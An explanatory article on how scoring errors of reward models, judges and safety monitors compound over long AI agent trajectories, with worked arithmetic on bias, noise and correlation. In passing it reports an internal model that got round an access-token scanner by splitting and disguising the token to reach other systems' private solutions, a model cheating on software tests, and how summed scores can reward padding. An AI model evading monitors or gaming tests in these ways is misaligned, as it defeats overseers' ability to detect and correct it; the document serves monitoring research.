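# How errors in learned reward models and monitors accumulate over long agent trajectories

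## Step scores and what counts as an error

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. People rarely have time to check every action, so developers have a second learned model rate what the agent does. Any model in that role, such as a reward model, judge or monitor, is a *scorer*. All scorers make mistakes. A verdict on a long task can rest on hundreds of ratings, so its accuracy depends on both how large the mistakes in those ratings are and how they combine.

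Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a date bug in its billing program. The agent lists the files, opens a few, runs the tests, edits a function, runs the tests again, and continues like this until it reports at step 200 that the bug is gone. A *step* is one action with its result, such as a command and the terminal's output. The full sequence of steps is a *trajectory*, and T is the number of steps in it, here 200.

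*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sets this out formally. The agent's state at step t consists of the instruction and all earlier actions and observations. The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and both become part of the state. The environment gives a reward only at the final step, T. In the billing case, that reward might depend on whether the finished program passes a hidden set of tests, so steps 1 to 199 have no rating unless a scorer supplies one.

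### What the scorers read and return

An *outcome reward model* reads the finished trajectory and returns one number, such as the probability that the result is right. A *process reward model* returns a number for each step, based on the trajectory up to that point. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two on written solutions to math problems. They trained the outcome model on whether the final answer was correct. For the process model, they paid people to label individual lines of the solutions, collecting about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. They then trained the model to predict after each line whether that line was correct.

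With agents, the step score often means something other than the chance that the step is correct. The process reward model that Xia and colleagues found most effective estimates the expected final reward from the agent's current state. So a score of 0.6 may mean a 60% chance that this step is correct, or that runs from this point collect 0.6 of the available reward on average. A sensible step in a hopeless situation would score high under the first meaning and low under the second.

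A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions and one or more trajectories, and has not been trained on rewards for this task. It can return a grade, a verdict or a choice between candidates. A *monitor* is any scorer whose output someone uses to raise an alarm, so a judge whose verdicts can stop a run is also a monitor. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a typical set-up in its February progress report. An agent worked on a software task while another model reviewed its actions and flagged any sign that the agent was also pursuing a second task. Detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models.

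Scorers have three main uses, and the same error does different damage in each.

The first use is choosing actions. In *best-of-N* selection, the agent produces N complete trajectories and the system keeps the one the scorer rates highest. In *beam search*, the scorer rates several possible next actions during the trajectory, and the agent continues from each of the best few. Xia and colleagues tried both with a small language model (8 billion parameters) on nine agent tasks. The model averaged 52.7 points without selection, 61.5 with best-of-5 using their process reward model, and 63.3 with beam search. Best-of-5 with an untrained judge averaged 52.1, slightly worse than no selection. Selection depends only on the ranking, so an error that raises every candidate's score by the same amount does no harm.

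Developers also use scores as rewards to train the agent through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The agent shifts towards steps that score higher, including steps that the scorer overrates. Lightman and colleagues did not train an agent this way, but they noted that a system that relies on a reward model for search or training is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

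A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a fixed threshold. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change a ranking, but it brings acceptable behaviour closer to triggering an alarm.

### The step error

The *step error* is the score given at a step minus the score that would be correct there:

e_t = given score at step t − correct score at step t

Suppose at step 30 the coding agent deletes a leap-year check because it takes the check for dead code. The correct score is 0.2 and the scorer gives 0.9, so e_30 = +0.7. A positive error means too much credit if the scorer is a reward model, or too much suspicion if it is a monitor whose score measures suspicion.

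The awkward part of the definition is "correct". It has to mean correct for this step given everything that came before it, since the same command can be harmless at step 5 and part of a break-in at step 150. And nobody observes the correct score directly. Scorers learn from a target that stands in for it, which splits the step error in two:

e_t = (given score − target) + (target − correct score)

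Training shrinks only the first bracket, the gap between the scorer's prediction and its target, so a scorer can match its targets closely and still be wrong. Xia and colleagues built their targets by running the agent to the end several times from a given state and averaging the final rewards. They then trained the scorer to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and that average. An average over a few runs is imprecise, and it depends on the agent that made the runs. In the mathematics experiments of Lightman and colleagues, the automatic check of the final answer gave full credit to solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

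Sometimes the outcome exposes a step error without locating it. Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions that their process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In each of these, they reasoned, the model had to be mistaken about at least one step, and they sent these solutions to the human labellers to find out which. (The inference is only as good as the answer check, which occasionally misgraded a solution.)

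A scorer's *bias* is its average error over many steps, and its *noise* is the variation of the errors around that average. For example, a scorer that is always 0.01 too high has only bias, while one that is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half has only noise. The average squared error of a step is b² + σ², where b is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Yes-or-no scorers can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a flag on acceptable behaviour, for instance when the coding agent empties its own temporary folder and the monitor reports destructive activity. A *miss* is a failure to flag unacceptable behaviour, for instance when the agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes and the monitor doesn't flag it.

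Errors in a monitor's suspicion scores cause false alarms or misses when they push a score across the alarm threshold. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the alarm goes off above 0.233. An acceptable step whose correct score is 0 then sets off the alarm 1% of the time, and an unacceptable step whose correct score is 0.3 is missed 25% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduces the miss rate to 16% but raises the false-alarm rate to 2.3%. At the original threshold, an upward bias of just 0.01 raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.3%.

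### The agent's own mistakes

The term "compounding errors" often refers to the agent's errors, not the scorer's. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), for example, reports that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. Lightman and colleagues likewise noted that one logical error can derail a much longer solution.

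The agent can make a mistake when the scorer doesn't, and vice versa. If the agent deletes the leap-year check and the scorer correctly gives that step 0.2, the step error is zero even though the agent made a mistake. If the scorer also gives 0.2 to the step that restores the check, the step error is large, although the agent did nothing wrong.

Agent errors and scorer errors also spread in different ways. If the agent makes a bad edit at step 30, it starts step 31 with damaged files, which affect every later action. A scorer that only observes doesn't change the files, so a scoring error at step 30 affects only the final verdict. But if the score is used to select the next action or train the agent, the scorer's error can cause the agent to make the same mistake.

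### Independent and correlated errors

Two step errors are *independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are *correlated* if they tend to be high together or low together.

Independent and correlated errors add up differently even over two steps. Suppose the error at each step is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. If the errors are independent, they have opposite signs half the time and cancel. If they are perfectly correlated, the second always equals the first, so the total is +0.2 or −0.2. Examining either step alone would not distinguish the two cases, because the error at each step has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both.

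The correlation ρ measures where a scorer falls between these cases, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always move together by the same amount. In this example, the two errors have the same sign with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so at ρ = 0.5 their signs match three times out of four.

It is easy to see how correlation could arise in the billing case. Suppose a judge misreads the company's request as permission to change the tests. It will then overrate every step in which the agent changes one, and the 50th such step offers no fresh chance of getting it right. The part of the error that is the same at every step of one trajectory is the *shared error*. In symbols,

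e_t = b + s + n_t

where b is the bias, s is the shared error and n_t is whatever remains at step t. The noise consists of s and n_t together. If the n_t are independent of one another and of s, and equally variable at every step, then ρ is simply the fraction of the noise variance that comes from s.

Within a single trajectory, s looks just like a bias, but it can average to zero across many trajectories because the judge may be too lenient about one request and too strict about the next. A scorer can therefore pass a test for bias on a large mixed collection of transcripts and still err in the same direction on all 200 steps of one run.

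### The running example

The following numbers come back throughout. They are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any particular product.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of steps, T | 200 |
| Bias of the step score | 0.01 per step |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 |
| False-alarm rate of the monitor | 1% per acceptable step |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so this is a fairly good scorer. Its average squared error per step is 0.01² + 0.1² = 0.0101, and the bias makes up about 1% of that. Someone who checks single steps would hardly notice the bias, because the typical error is ten times as large. Even if the errors are independent, it would take about 400 checked steps for the average error to be two standard errors from zero. Over a long trajectory, the bias can matter far more than its share of the squared error suggests, because it adds up across steps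 while the noise can partly cancel.

The table leaves ρ open. All four values are compatible with errors that are fully independent and with errors that are almost entirely shared.

### Why length matters now

Agents are taking on longer tasks. Task length is usually measured by the *50% time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model should complete half the time. Until this autumn, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. On 20 November 2026 it published an update that uses much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the main figures from The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's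 GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

These figures measure the difficulty of a task in human hours, not T. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Results from everyday research work are also weaker. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents in October was 46% on tasks of two to four human hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight.

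Scoring long runs is already a practical problem for METR. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and human reviewers then decide on the flagged runs. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated those runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considered none of the values reliable. Part of that gap comes from the policy choice of how to count a cheating run. Detection errors also affect the estimate, because a missed cheat counts as a success and a false alarm removes a genuine one. Language models cannot yet take over all such judgments. Newsroom America's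 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a finding from the November update that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) shows why single actions are the wrong thing to check. An internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at runtime, so that the token never appeared in one piece. Each step could look acceptable in isolation, so a monitor that scores steps separately may make no error by its own standard and still miss what the sequence is doing. The correct score for a step therefore has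 to depend on the earlier steps.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI gave no rates for misses or false alarms, though it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. So it is hard to tell from this account how well such a monitor would work over a run ten times as long.

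That depends on how fast a scorer's errors grow with T and on which known results about that growth hold only if errors at different steps are independent.

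## How the combining rule sets the growth of error

A scorer that rates every step of a 200-step trajectory produces 200 scores, but the person deciding whether to accept the work or stop the agent needs one verdict. The *combining rule* turns the step scores into that verdict, usually by taking their sum, mean, product or minimum. The choice of rule can determine whether the same step errors leave the verdict accurate or make it useless.

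In the running example, each step has a bias of 0.01 and noise of 0.1. We assume for now that the noise is independent across steps. This assumption is favourable for most rules, though several of the results hold without it.

### Adding and averaging

If the verdict is the sum of the step scores, its error is the sum of the step errors:

E = e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T

The bias of a sum is the sum of the biases, so a bias of b per step becomes Tb over T steps, here 200 × 0.01 = 2.0. This holds regardless of how the errors are related. Noise grows more slowly if the errors are uncorrelated between steps, because it partly cancels. The variances then add up to Tσ² = 200 × 0.01 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of σ√T = 1.41. Errors with a common cause cancel less, and their noise can grow as fast as the bias.

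The bias and the noise of the sum are equal at T = (σ/b)² = 100 steps. After that the bias is larger, so a developer should reduce the bias first. Over 200 steps, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the sum is 2.45. Halving the noise reduces it to 2.12, while halving the bias reduces it to 1.73. The claim that total error grows as √T assumes that step errors have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated.

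The mean is the sum divided by T. Its bias stays at 0.01, and its noise falls to 0.1/√200 = 0.007. The ratio of bias to noise is the same as for the sum. The two rules rank trajectories of equal length identically, but they can rank trajectories of different lengths differently.

### Why sums favour long trajectories

Suppose the coding agent makes two attempts at the date bug, one of 200 steps and one of 300, and their correct scores add up to the same total. The bias adds 2.0 to the first total and 3.0 to the second, so the longer attempt gains 1.0 from its length alone. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, noise gives the difference between the totals a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the longer attempt gets the higher total 67% of the time instead of 50%. A negative bias would favour the shorter attempt. When the bias is positive, training on such sums rewards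 an agent for padding its work, which is one route to reward hacking.

Some of the preference for length would remain even with a perfect scorer, because if scores run from 0 to 1, every extra step adds to the sum. Designers can avoid this by giving zero to a step that neither helps nor harms, but a bias in the scorer then brings the problem back.

Averaging removes the effect of a uniform bias, because both attempts then carry the same 0.01. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, chose the mean for this reason. Their scorer rates computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through clicks and typing. It assigns each step to one of nine classes, and a fixed rubric turns the class into a score. Completing part of the task earns +0.15, reversing an earlier mistake +0.05 and a routine step 0. A detour costs 0.05, and a wrong action that spoils later work costs 0.15. The reward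 for a trajectory of N steps is

R = S + (2/N) × (sum of the N step scores)

where S is a separate score for the trajectory as a whole.

The training method makes averaging even more effective. It runs the agent eight times on the same goal and judges each run relative to the group's average reward. When step scores are averaged, a uniform bias adds the same constant to all eight rewards, so subtracting the group average removes it. If the scores were summed instead, the bias would add more to longer runs, and some of it would remain after the subtraction.

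Test results from Wan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the bias. They tested their scorer on 5,634 human-labelled steps, about 500 of which were erroneous. It found 33% of the erroneous steps, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were erroneous. It therefore missed roughly 335 erroneous steps and wrongly flagged 205 correct ones, so on balance it was too lenient. If each mistake shifted a step score by 0.15, the bias would be about +0.0035 per step. Summed over 200 steps, the bias would reach about 0.7, more than the credit for completing four parts of the task. The estimate is rough because the real shifts vary by class and the benchmark deliberately keeps hard cases.

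The evidence that averaged step scores help is limited. In one comparison on presentation-software tasks, adding them raised the agent's success on held-out tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so a single pair of runs isn't conclusive, and the comparison didn't include summed scores. Training trajectories also stopped after 15 steps, a length at which one wrong action lowers the reward by 0.02. Over 200 steps, it would lower the reward by only 0.0015.

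This dilution is a drawback of averaging, and it is worse for a monitor. If one step should get a suspicion score of 0.9 and the other 199 should get 0, the correct mean is 0.0045, which is less than half the bias.

### Multiplying probabilities

In their mathematics experiments, Lightman and colleagues multiplied their process reward model's step scores to estimate the probability that every step of a solution is correct. Multiplying is valid even when the steps depend on one another, as long as each probability assumes that all earlier steps are correct. Their training data suited this assumption because they used labels only up to the first mistake in a solution.

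When step probabilities are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If the scorer overestimates the probability at every step by 1%, the product over 200 steps is too high by a factor of 1.01^200, or about 7.3. For example, if each step has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all 200 are correct is 1.8%, but the scorer's estimate of 98.98% per step gives 12.9%. A 1% underestimate at every step would shrink the product to 0.13 of its correct value. Both results assume the same relative error at each step, but they do not require independence.

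Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the earlier results for noise apply to the logarithm of the product. Over 200 steps, independent noise of 10% per step (possible only when the probabilities are well below 1) gives this logarithm a standard deviation of about 1.4, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the product by about four. Noise also lowers the typical product, since an overestimate of 10% and an underestimate of 10% multiply to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Combined with the 1% bias, the median product is too high by a factor of 2.7, instead of the 7.3 that the bias alone would give. The average factor across many trajectories is still 7.3 because a few very large overestimates raise it. This average requires the errors to be fully independent, not just uncorrelated.

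When a step is certainly correct, its score should be 1, so the scorer can only err by scoring it too low, and its errors cannot average zero. If it gives 0.99 to every step of a flawless trajectory, the product is 0.13 after 200 steps and 0.05 after 300. The product can therefore penalise longer trajectories, whereas a sum of scores with a positive bias rewards them. Lightman and colleagues noted a slight bias of this kind against solutions with more steps.

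In their experiments, the choice of rule hardly mattered. They selected the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Choosing by the product gave a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, against 77.6% for the minimum, a difference of three problems. When they counted ambiguous lines as incorrect, the minimum did better, 77.8% to 77.4%. But their training set averaged about 11 labelled lines per solution, and a 1% overestimate per line grows to only 12% over 11 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about trajectories of 200 steps.

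Multiplying step scores also suits agents less well than it suits proofs. A coding agent can make a bad edit and undo it in the next step. If the bad edit scores 0.1, the trajectory's product can never exceed 0.1, even if the finished program is perfect.

### Taking the lowest score

The minimum has the same problem with repaired mistakes, but it doesn't compound small errors. If every step error is at most ε in either direction, the error of the minimum is also at most ε, regardless of the trajectory's length or how the step errors are correlated. This bound also holds for the mean.

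Noise with a mean of zero can still heavily bias the verdict under the minimum rule, because the lowest score tends to come from a step with a large negative error. Suppose all 200 steps deserve a score of 0.8. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest error is on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. Noise alone therefore lowers the verdict by about 0.27, and with the bias of +0.01 the verdict averages 0.54.

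The average drop in the minimum grows very slowly with trajectory length. Whatever the correlation between normal errors, it can't exceed σ√(2 ln T), which is 0.33 at 200 steps when σ = 0.1. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the average drop is zero because every score shifts by the same amount. Positive correlation therefore reduces the drop in the minimum, although it makes a sum noisier.

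The drop also disappears when one step is far worse than the rest. A step that deserves 0.2 will almost always get the lowest score, so the verdict contains only that step's ordinary error. Intermediate cases are harder, because a mediocre step that deserves 0.5 is difficult to distinguish from whichever of 199 good steps has the largest downward error. Taking the maximum pushes the result up instead of down. A monitor that reports its highest suspicion score will be about 0.27 too high on a harmless trajectory of 200 steps, and repeated checks cause false alarms for the same reason.

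The gap between the rules widens with length:

| Rule and source of error | T = 20 | T = 200 | T = 2,000 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, bias | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 | Same average error at each step |
| Sum, noise | 0.45 | 1.41 | 4.5 | No correlation |
| Mean, bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Same average error at each step |
| Mean, noise | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.002 | No correlation |
| Product, 1% overestimate | × 1.2 | × 7.3 | × 440 million | Same relative error at each step |
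| Minimum, noise | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.34 | Independent normal errors, equally good steps |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a product can be 440 million times too high only if the correct value is tiny. In practice, a product over thousands of steps is close to zero unless nearly every score is almost exactly 1.

### Bounds from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has results for sums that assume much less. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the reward at step t counts γ^(t−1) times as much as the first. Suppose a scorer supplies the rewards and no step error is larger than ε. In the worst case all the errors have the same sign, so the error in the return is at most

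ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = ε(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting (γ = 1) this sum is Tε. With discounting it never exceeds ε/(1 − γ), however long the trajectory.

This is the reward part of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result that limits how far a value computed in a learned model of an environment can be from the true value. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) proves a version with two terms. One adds up the average size of the reward error at each step, and the other covers mistakes in predicting what the agent's actions will do. The full theorem assumes a deterministic environment and a policy that chooses actions without looking at the current state, which rules out most agents. If the predictions are exact, however, the second term is zero and the reward term alone bounds the error for any policy, even if the reward errors are correlated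 or don't average to zero.

The bound on the total error can be loose. If every step error is +0.1 or −0.1, the bound for 200 undiscounted steps is 20. Independent errors with a mean of zero would typically give a total of about 1.41, roughly a fourteenth of the bound. If every step has the same error, though, the total can reach 20.

With γ = 0.99, the bound never exceeds 10 at any length, and it is 8.7 for 200 steps. Discounting limits the error by giving later steps less weight, so the reward at step 200 counts only 0.135 times as much as the reward at step 1. In the billing case, the true reward arrives at step 200, so discounting suppresses most of the information along with the error.

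These bounds apply to the value of one fixed course of action. Someone who uses the scores to choose between two courses can overrate the worse one and underrate the better one, so the loss can be twice the bound. It can grow further if the agent makes a new choice from faulty values at every step. For a simple planner that does this, Talvitie bounds the loss by 4/(1 − γ) times the value error, plus the planner's own error. With reward errors of at most ε and exact predictions, the first term is 4ε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 4, out of a largest possible return of 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 400, four times the largest possible return, so the bound is no longer informative.

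### Scoring predicted states

Some agents plan ahead with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the state that follows an action. The planner applies the world model repeatedly, feeding each prediction into the next, and a reward model scores these predicted states instead of the real states considered so far. The reward model then makes its own errors on inputs that are already wrong.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, work out how these errors build up. Their main subject is environments that form networks of tools and agents, but this particular derivation applies to world models generally. Let d_k be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps. Each prediction adds a new error of at most ε_F and multiplies the old distance by at most L_F:

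d_(k+1) ≤ L_F × d_k + ε_F

If L_F = 1 and the starting state is correct, the distance after k steps is at most kε_F. The reward model turns a distance d into a reward error of at most L_R × d, and adds its own error of at most ε_R. Its total error at step k is therefore at most L_R kε_F + ε_R. Adding this up from k = 0 to T − 1 gives

L_R ε_F (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) + ε_R T = L_R ε_F T(T − 1)/2 + ε_R T

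The T² growth comes entirely from errors in the predicted states, while the reward model's error grows in proportion to T. With L_R = 1, ε_F = 0.001 and ε_R = 0.01, state prediction contributes 19.9 over 200 steps and the reward model contributes 2.0, even though the prediction error per step is ten times smaller. Over 400 steps, the contributions grow to 79.8 and 4.0.

The result assumes limits on the errors and on how strongly the models react to a changed state, but it doesn't assume that the errors are independent or have a mean of zero. The bounds depend heavily on L_F. At L_F = 0.9, old errors fade, the distance never exceeds 0.01, and the prediction part stays below 2.0 over 200 steps. At L_F = 1.01, the distance bound reaches 0.63 at step 200, compared with 0.20 at L_F = 1, and continues to grow exponentially.

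Quadratic growth is a worst case, and most of the models that Song and Cai simulated stayed well below it. Across seven network shapes, five of the six world models had a lower median prediction error after 48 steps than after one. In networks with fixed links, disturbances faded quickly, as they would with a low L_F. Planning losses were nevertheless much larger at 32 steps than at one. A coding agent's environment may dampen errors less, since a wrongly predicted file stays wrong in every later prediction.

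A reward can also be correct when the predicted state is wrong. Talvitie demonstrates this with a simple video game in which a ship shoots at targets. The world model predicts each pixel from too small an area of the screen to draw explosions correctly. A hand-written reward function that is perfect in the real game gives points only when the image shows the correct explosion, so it gave none for hits in the predicted images, and planning with it failed. Talvitie then trained a reward model on predicted images paired with the rewards from the real game, and performance became comparable to planning with a perfect world model. This works because, by a second theorem in the paper, the value error is at most the discounted sum of the differences between the real rewards and the rewards given to the predicted states. If training keeps each difference below ε, the undiscounted total is again at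 most Tε, however wrong the predicted states are.

Even when prediction errors are independent, the total reward error grows faster than √T here, because each predicted state includes the effects of all earlier errors, which makes the reward errors correlated. Suppose the prediction errors are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, L_F = 1, and the reward changes in proportion to the state. The first prediction error then affects 199 later rewards, the second affects 198, and so on. The total has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √(1² + 2² + … + 199²), about 1.6. That is far below the worst case of 19.9, but it grows as T^1.5, faster than the linear growth of bias in an ordinary sum.

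## Correlated errors in summed and averaged scores

Step errors can be correlated even without a planner's predicted states, because the same model rates every step of one agent's attempt at a task. The judge that misreads the billing request is one example. The agent's habits can also correlate errors. A judge that overrates confident explanations will overrate the whole trajectory of an agent that always sounds confident. A judge's error rates can therefore depend on the trajectories it rates, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they do not in general carry over from one agent to another.

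Correlation leaves the bias of a sum unchanged, but not its noise.

### Counting pairs of errors

Set the bias aside for now, so that every step error averages zero across trajectories and has standard deviation σ. The variance of the total E is then the average of E². For two steps,

E² = e_1² + e_2² + 2e_1e_2

The first two terms average σ² each, and by the definition of correlation the product e_1e_2 averages ρσ². The variance of the sum is therefore 2σ²(1 + ρ). With σ = 0.1, it is 0.02 for independent errors and 0.04 for perfectly correlated ones.

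A longer sum works the same way, but it has many more products. Write ρ_k for the correlation between errors that are k steps apart, and assume that it depends only on this distance. A trajectory of T steps has T − 1 pairs of neighbours, T − 2 pairs that are two steps apart, and T − k pairs that are k steps apart. Each pair appears twice in the square, so

Var(E) = σ²[T + 2 × (sum over k from 1 to T − 1 of (T − k)ρ_k)]

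Physicists need the same formula for computer simulations in which each state resembles the one before. *Scale Setting and Topological Observables in Pure SU(2) LGT* (2019) derives it by counting pairs in this way.

The first T in the brackets comes from the errors' own variances, and the rest comes from pairs of errors. A 200-step trajectory has 19,900 pairs, almost a hundred for every step, so even a weak correlation can account for most of the total variance.

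### Shared and fading correlation

With no correlation, the formula gives the familiar σ√T, or 1.41 for 200 steps. Now suppose that every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, no matter how far apart the steps are. This is what a shared error produces. In the notation e_t = b + s + n_t, the shared error s has 10% of the noise variance and the remainder n_t has 90%. The sum of the (T − k) terms is just the number of pairs, so

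Var(E) = σ²[T + T(T − 1)ρ] = 0.01 × [200 + 3,980] = 41.8

The standard deviation of the sum is 6.5, more than four times what it would be if the errors were independent. The shared error is small at any one step, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.095 for the rest of the error. But it enters the sum 200 times with the same sign, so it accounts for 96% of the variance. For long trajectories the standard deviation approaches σ√ρ × T, so the noise grows in proportion to T, as bias does.

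Correlation can also fade with distance. The coding agent might spend a stretch of steps in a file whose purpose the scorer has misunderstood, and then move on to a file that the scorer understands. As a simple model, let the error be +0.1 or −0.1 and keep its sign from one step to the next with probability 95%. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of 0.9, errors ten steps apart 0.35, and errors fifty steps apart only 0.005. In general ρ_k = 0.9^k, and for trajectories of more than about 50 steps the formula comes to

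Var(E) ≈ σ²[T + 2(9T − 90)] = σ²[19T − 180]

For 200 steps this is 36.2, which gives a standard deviation of 6.0. The variance still grows in proportion to T, so the noise still grows as √T, but it is larger by a fixed factor. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the general rule that, in the long run, fading correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + …), which here is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. The rule requires the correlations to add up to a finite number, which a shared correlation of 0.1 does not do because it never fades.

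| Correlation between step errors | Noise of the sum, T = 20 | T = 200 | T = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 1.41 | 4.5 |
| Shared, 0.1 between all steps | 0.76 | 6.5 | 63.4 |
| Fading, 0.9 between neighbours | 1.5 | 6.0 | 19.4 |

Fading correlation adds more noise than shared correlation in short trajectories, and the two add about the same amount at 170 steps. They are still hard to tell apart at 200 steps, but at 2,000 steps the noise from shared correlation is more than three times as large. With shared correlation, the standard deviation grows from 6.5 at 200 steps to 63 at 2,000 steps, whereas scaling the first figure by √10 would predict 20.

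Measuring the average correlation at one trajectory length isn't enough to tell the shared case from the fading case. Over all pairs of steps in a 200-step trajectory, the average is 0.1 in the shared case and 0.086 in the fading case. At 2,000 steps, it is still 0.1 in the shared case but only 0.009 in the fading case, because the steps in most pairs are far apart.

A real scorer probably makes both kinds of error. Suppose that 1% of the noise variance is shared by all steps and the rest fades as before. The standard deviation of the sum is then 6.3 at 200 steps, barely above the 6.0 without the shared part. At 2,000 steps it is 28 instead of 19, and at 20,000 steps it is 209 instead of 62. So a test on 200-step trajectories can easily miss a shared error that dominates at 20,000 steps.

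### What this changes about bias

With fading correlation, the bias overtakes the noise after about 1,900 steps instead of 100. With a shared correlation of 0.1, the bias never overtakes the noise, because both grow in proportion to T and the noise stays at least three times as large. In the running example, any shared correlation above (b/σ)² = 0.01 keeps the bias below the noise.

The advice to reduce bias first in long trajectories therefore assumes that errors are independent across steps. With a shared correlation of 0.1, the typical error of a 200-step sum is 6.8. Halving the bias lowers it to 6.5, while halving the noise lowers it to 3.8. But the noise reduction has to include the shared error. Removing all of the independent remainder n_t and none of the shared error would lower the noise of the sum only from 6.5 to 6.3.

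Even when the bias is positive, a particular total can be too low. If the errors are normally distributed, the scorer in the running example gives a 200-step trajectory too low a total 38% of the time when the errors share a correlation of 0.1, and 8% of the time when they are independent.

The effect of a shared error depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a system compares several attempts at the date bug, and the judge misreads the request in the same way each time, shifting every attempt's mean step score by the same amount. The error then acts like a uniform bias, which does not change a ranking by mean score but distorts a ranking by total score when the attempts differ in length. If the error instead comes from something that varies between attempts, such as how confidently the agent explains itself, it distorts both rankings even when the attempts are the same length.

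### The effective number of steps

Averaging is supposed to make a verdict more precise. Dividing the total by T gives the noise of the mean under a shared correlation:

σ × √([1 + (T − 1)ρ]/T)

For a mean of m independent scores, the noise would be σ/√m. The two are equal when

m = T/[1 + (T − 1)ρ]

This m is the *effective number of steps*. For T = 200 and ρ = 0.1 it is 200/20.9 = 9.6, so averaging the 200 scores reduces noise less than averaging ten independent ones would. The first 20 steps already give m = 6.9, and going from 200 to 2,000 steps raises it only from 9.6 to 9.96. It stays below 1/ρ = 10 however long the trajectory is. The noise of the mean is 0.0323 at 200 steps and cannot fall below σ√ρ = 0.0316. With independent errors, it would be 0.007 at 200 steps and 0.002 at 2,000.

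The formula also works for other patterns of correlation if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. In the fading case, 200 steps are worth 11 independent scores, and 2,000 steps are worth 106. The number of independent scores has no ceiling, because every 19 further steps add roughly one more.

Treating correlated errors as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose an evaluator treats the 200 scores as independent and reports their mean with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.014. If the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the interval contains the correct mean only about a third of the time. The choice of steps also matters when people check scores for bias. Checking all 200 steps in each of two trajectories is about as precise as 19 independent checks. Checking one step in each of 400 trajectories requires the same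 number of labels but gives 400 independent checks, provided the trajectories are unrelated.

The same problem occurs in panels of judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten judges (five small open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt) which of two responses was better. On 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted labels, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. In one comparison of 100 pairs, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference (z = 2.03), but a test that counted each pair once did not (z = 1.52). On some kinds of question, this reversal occurred in up to 28% of the comparisons.

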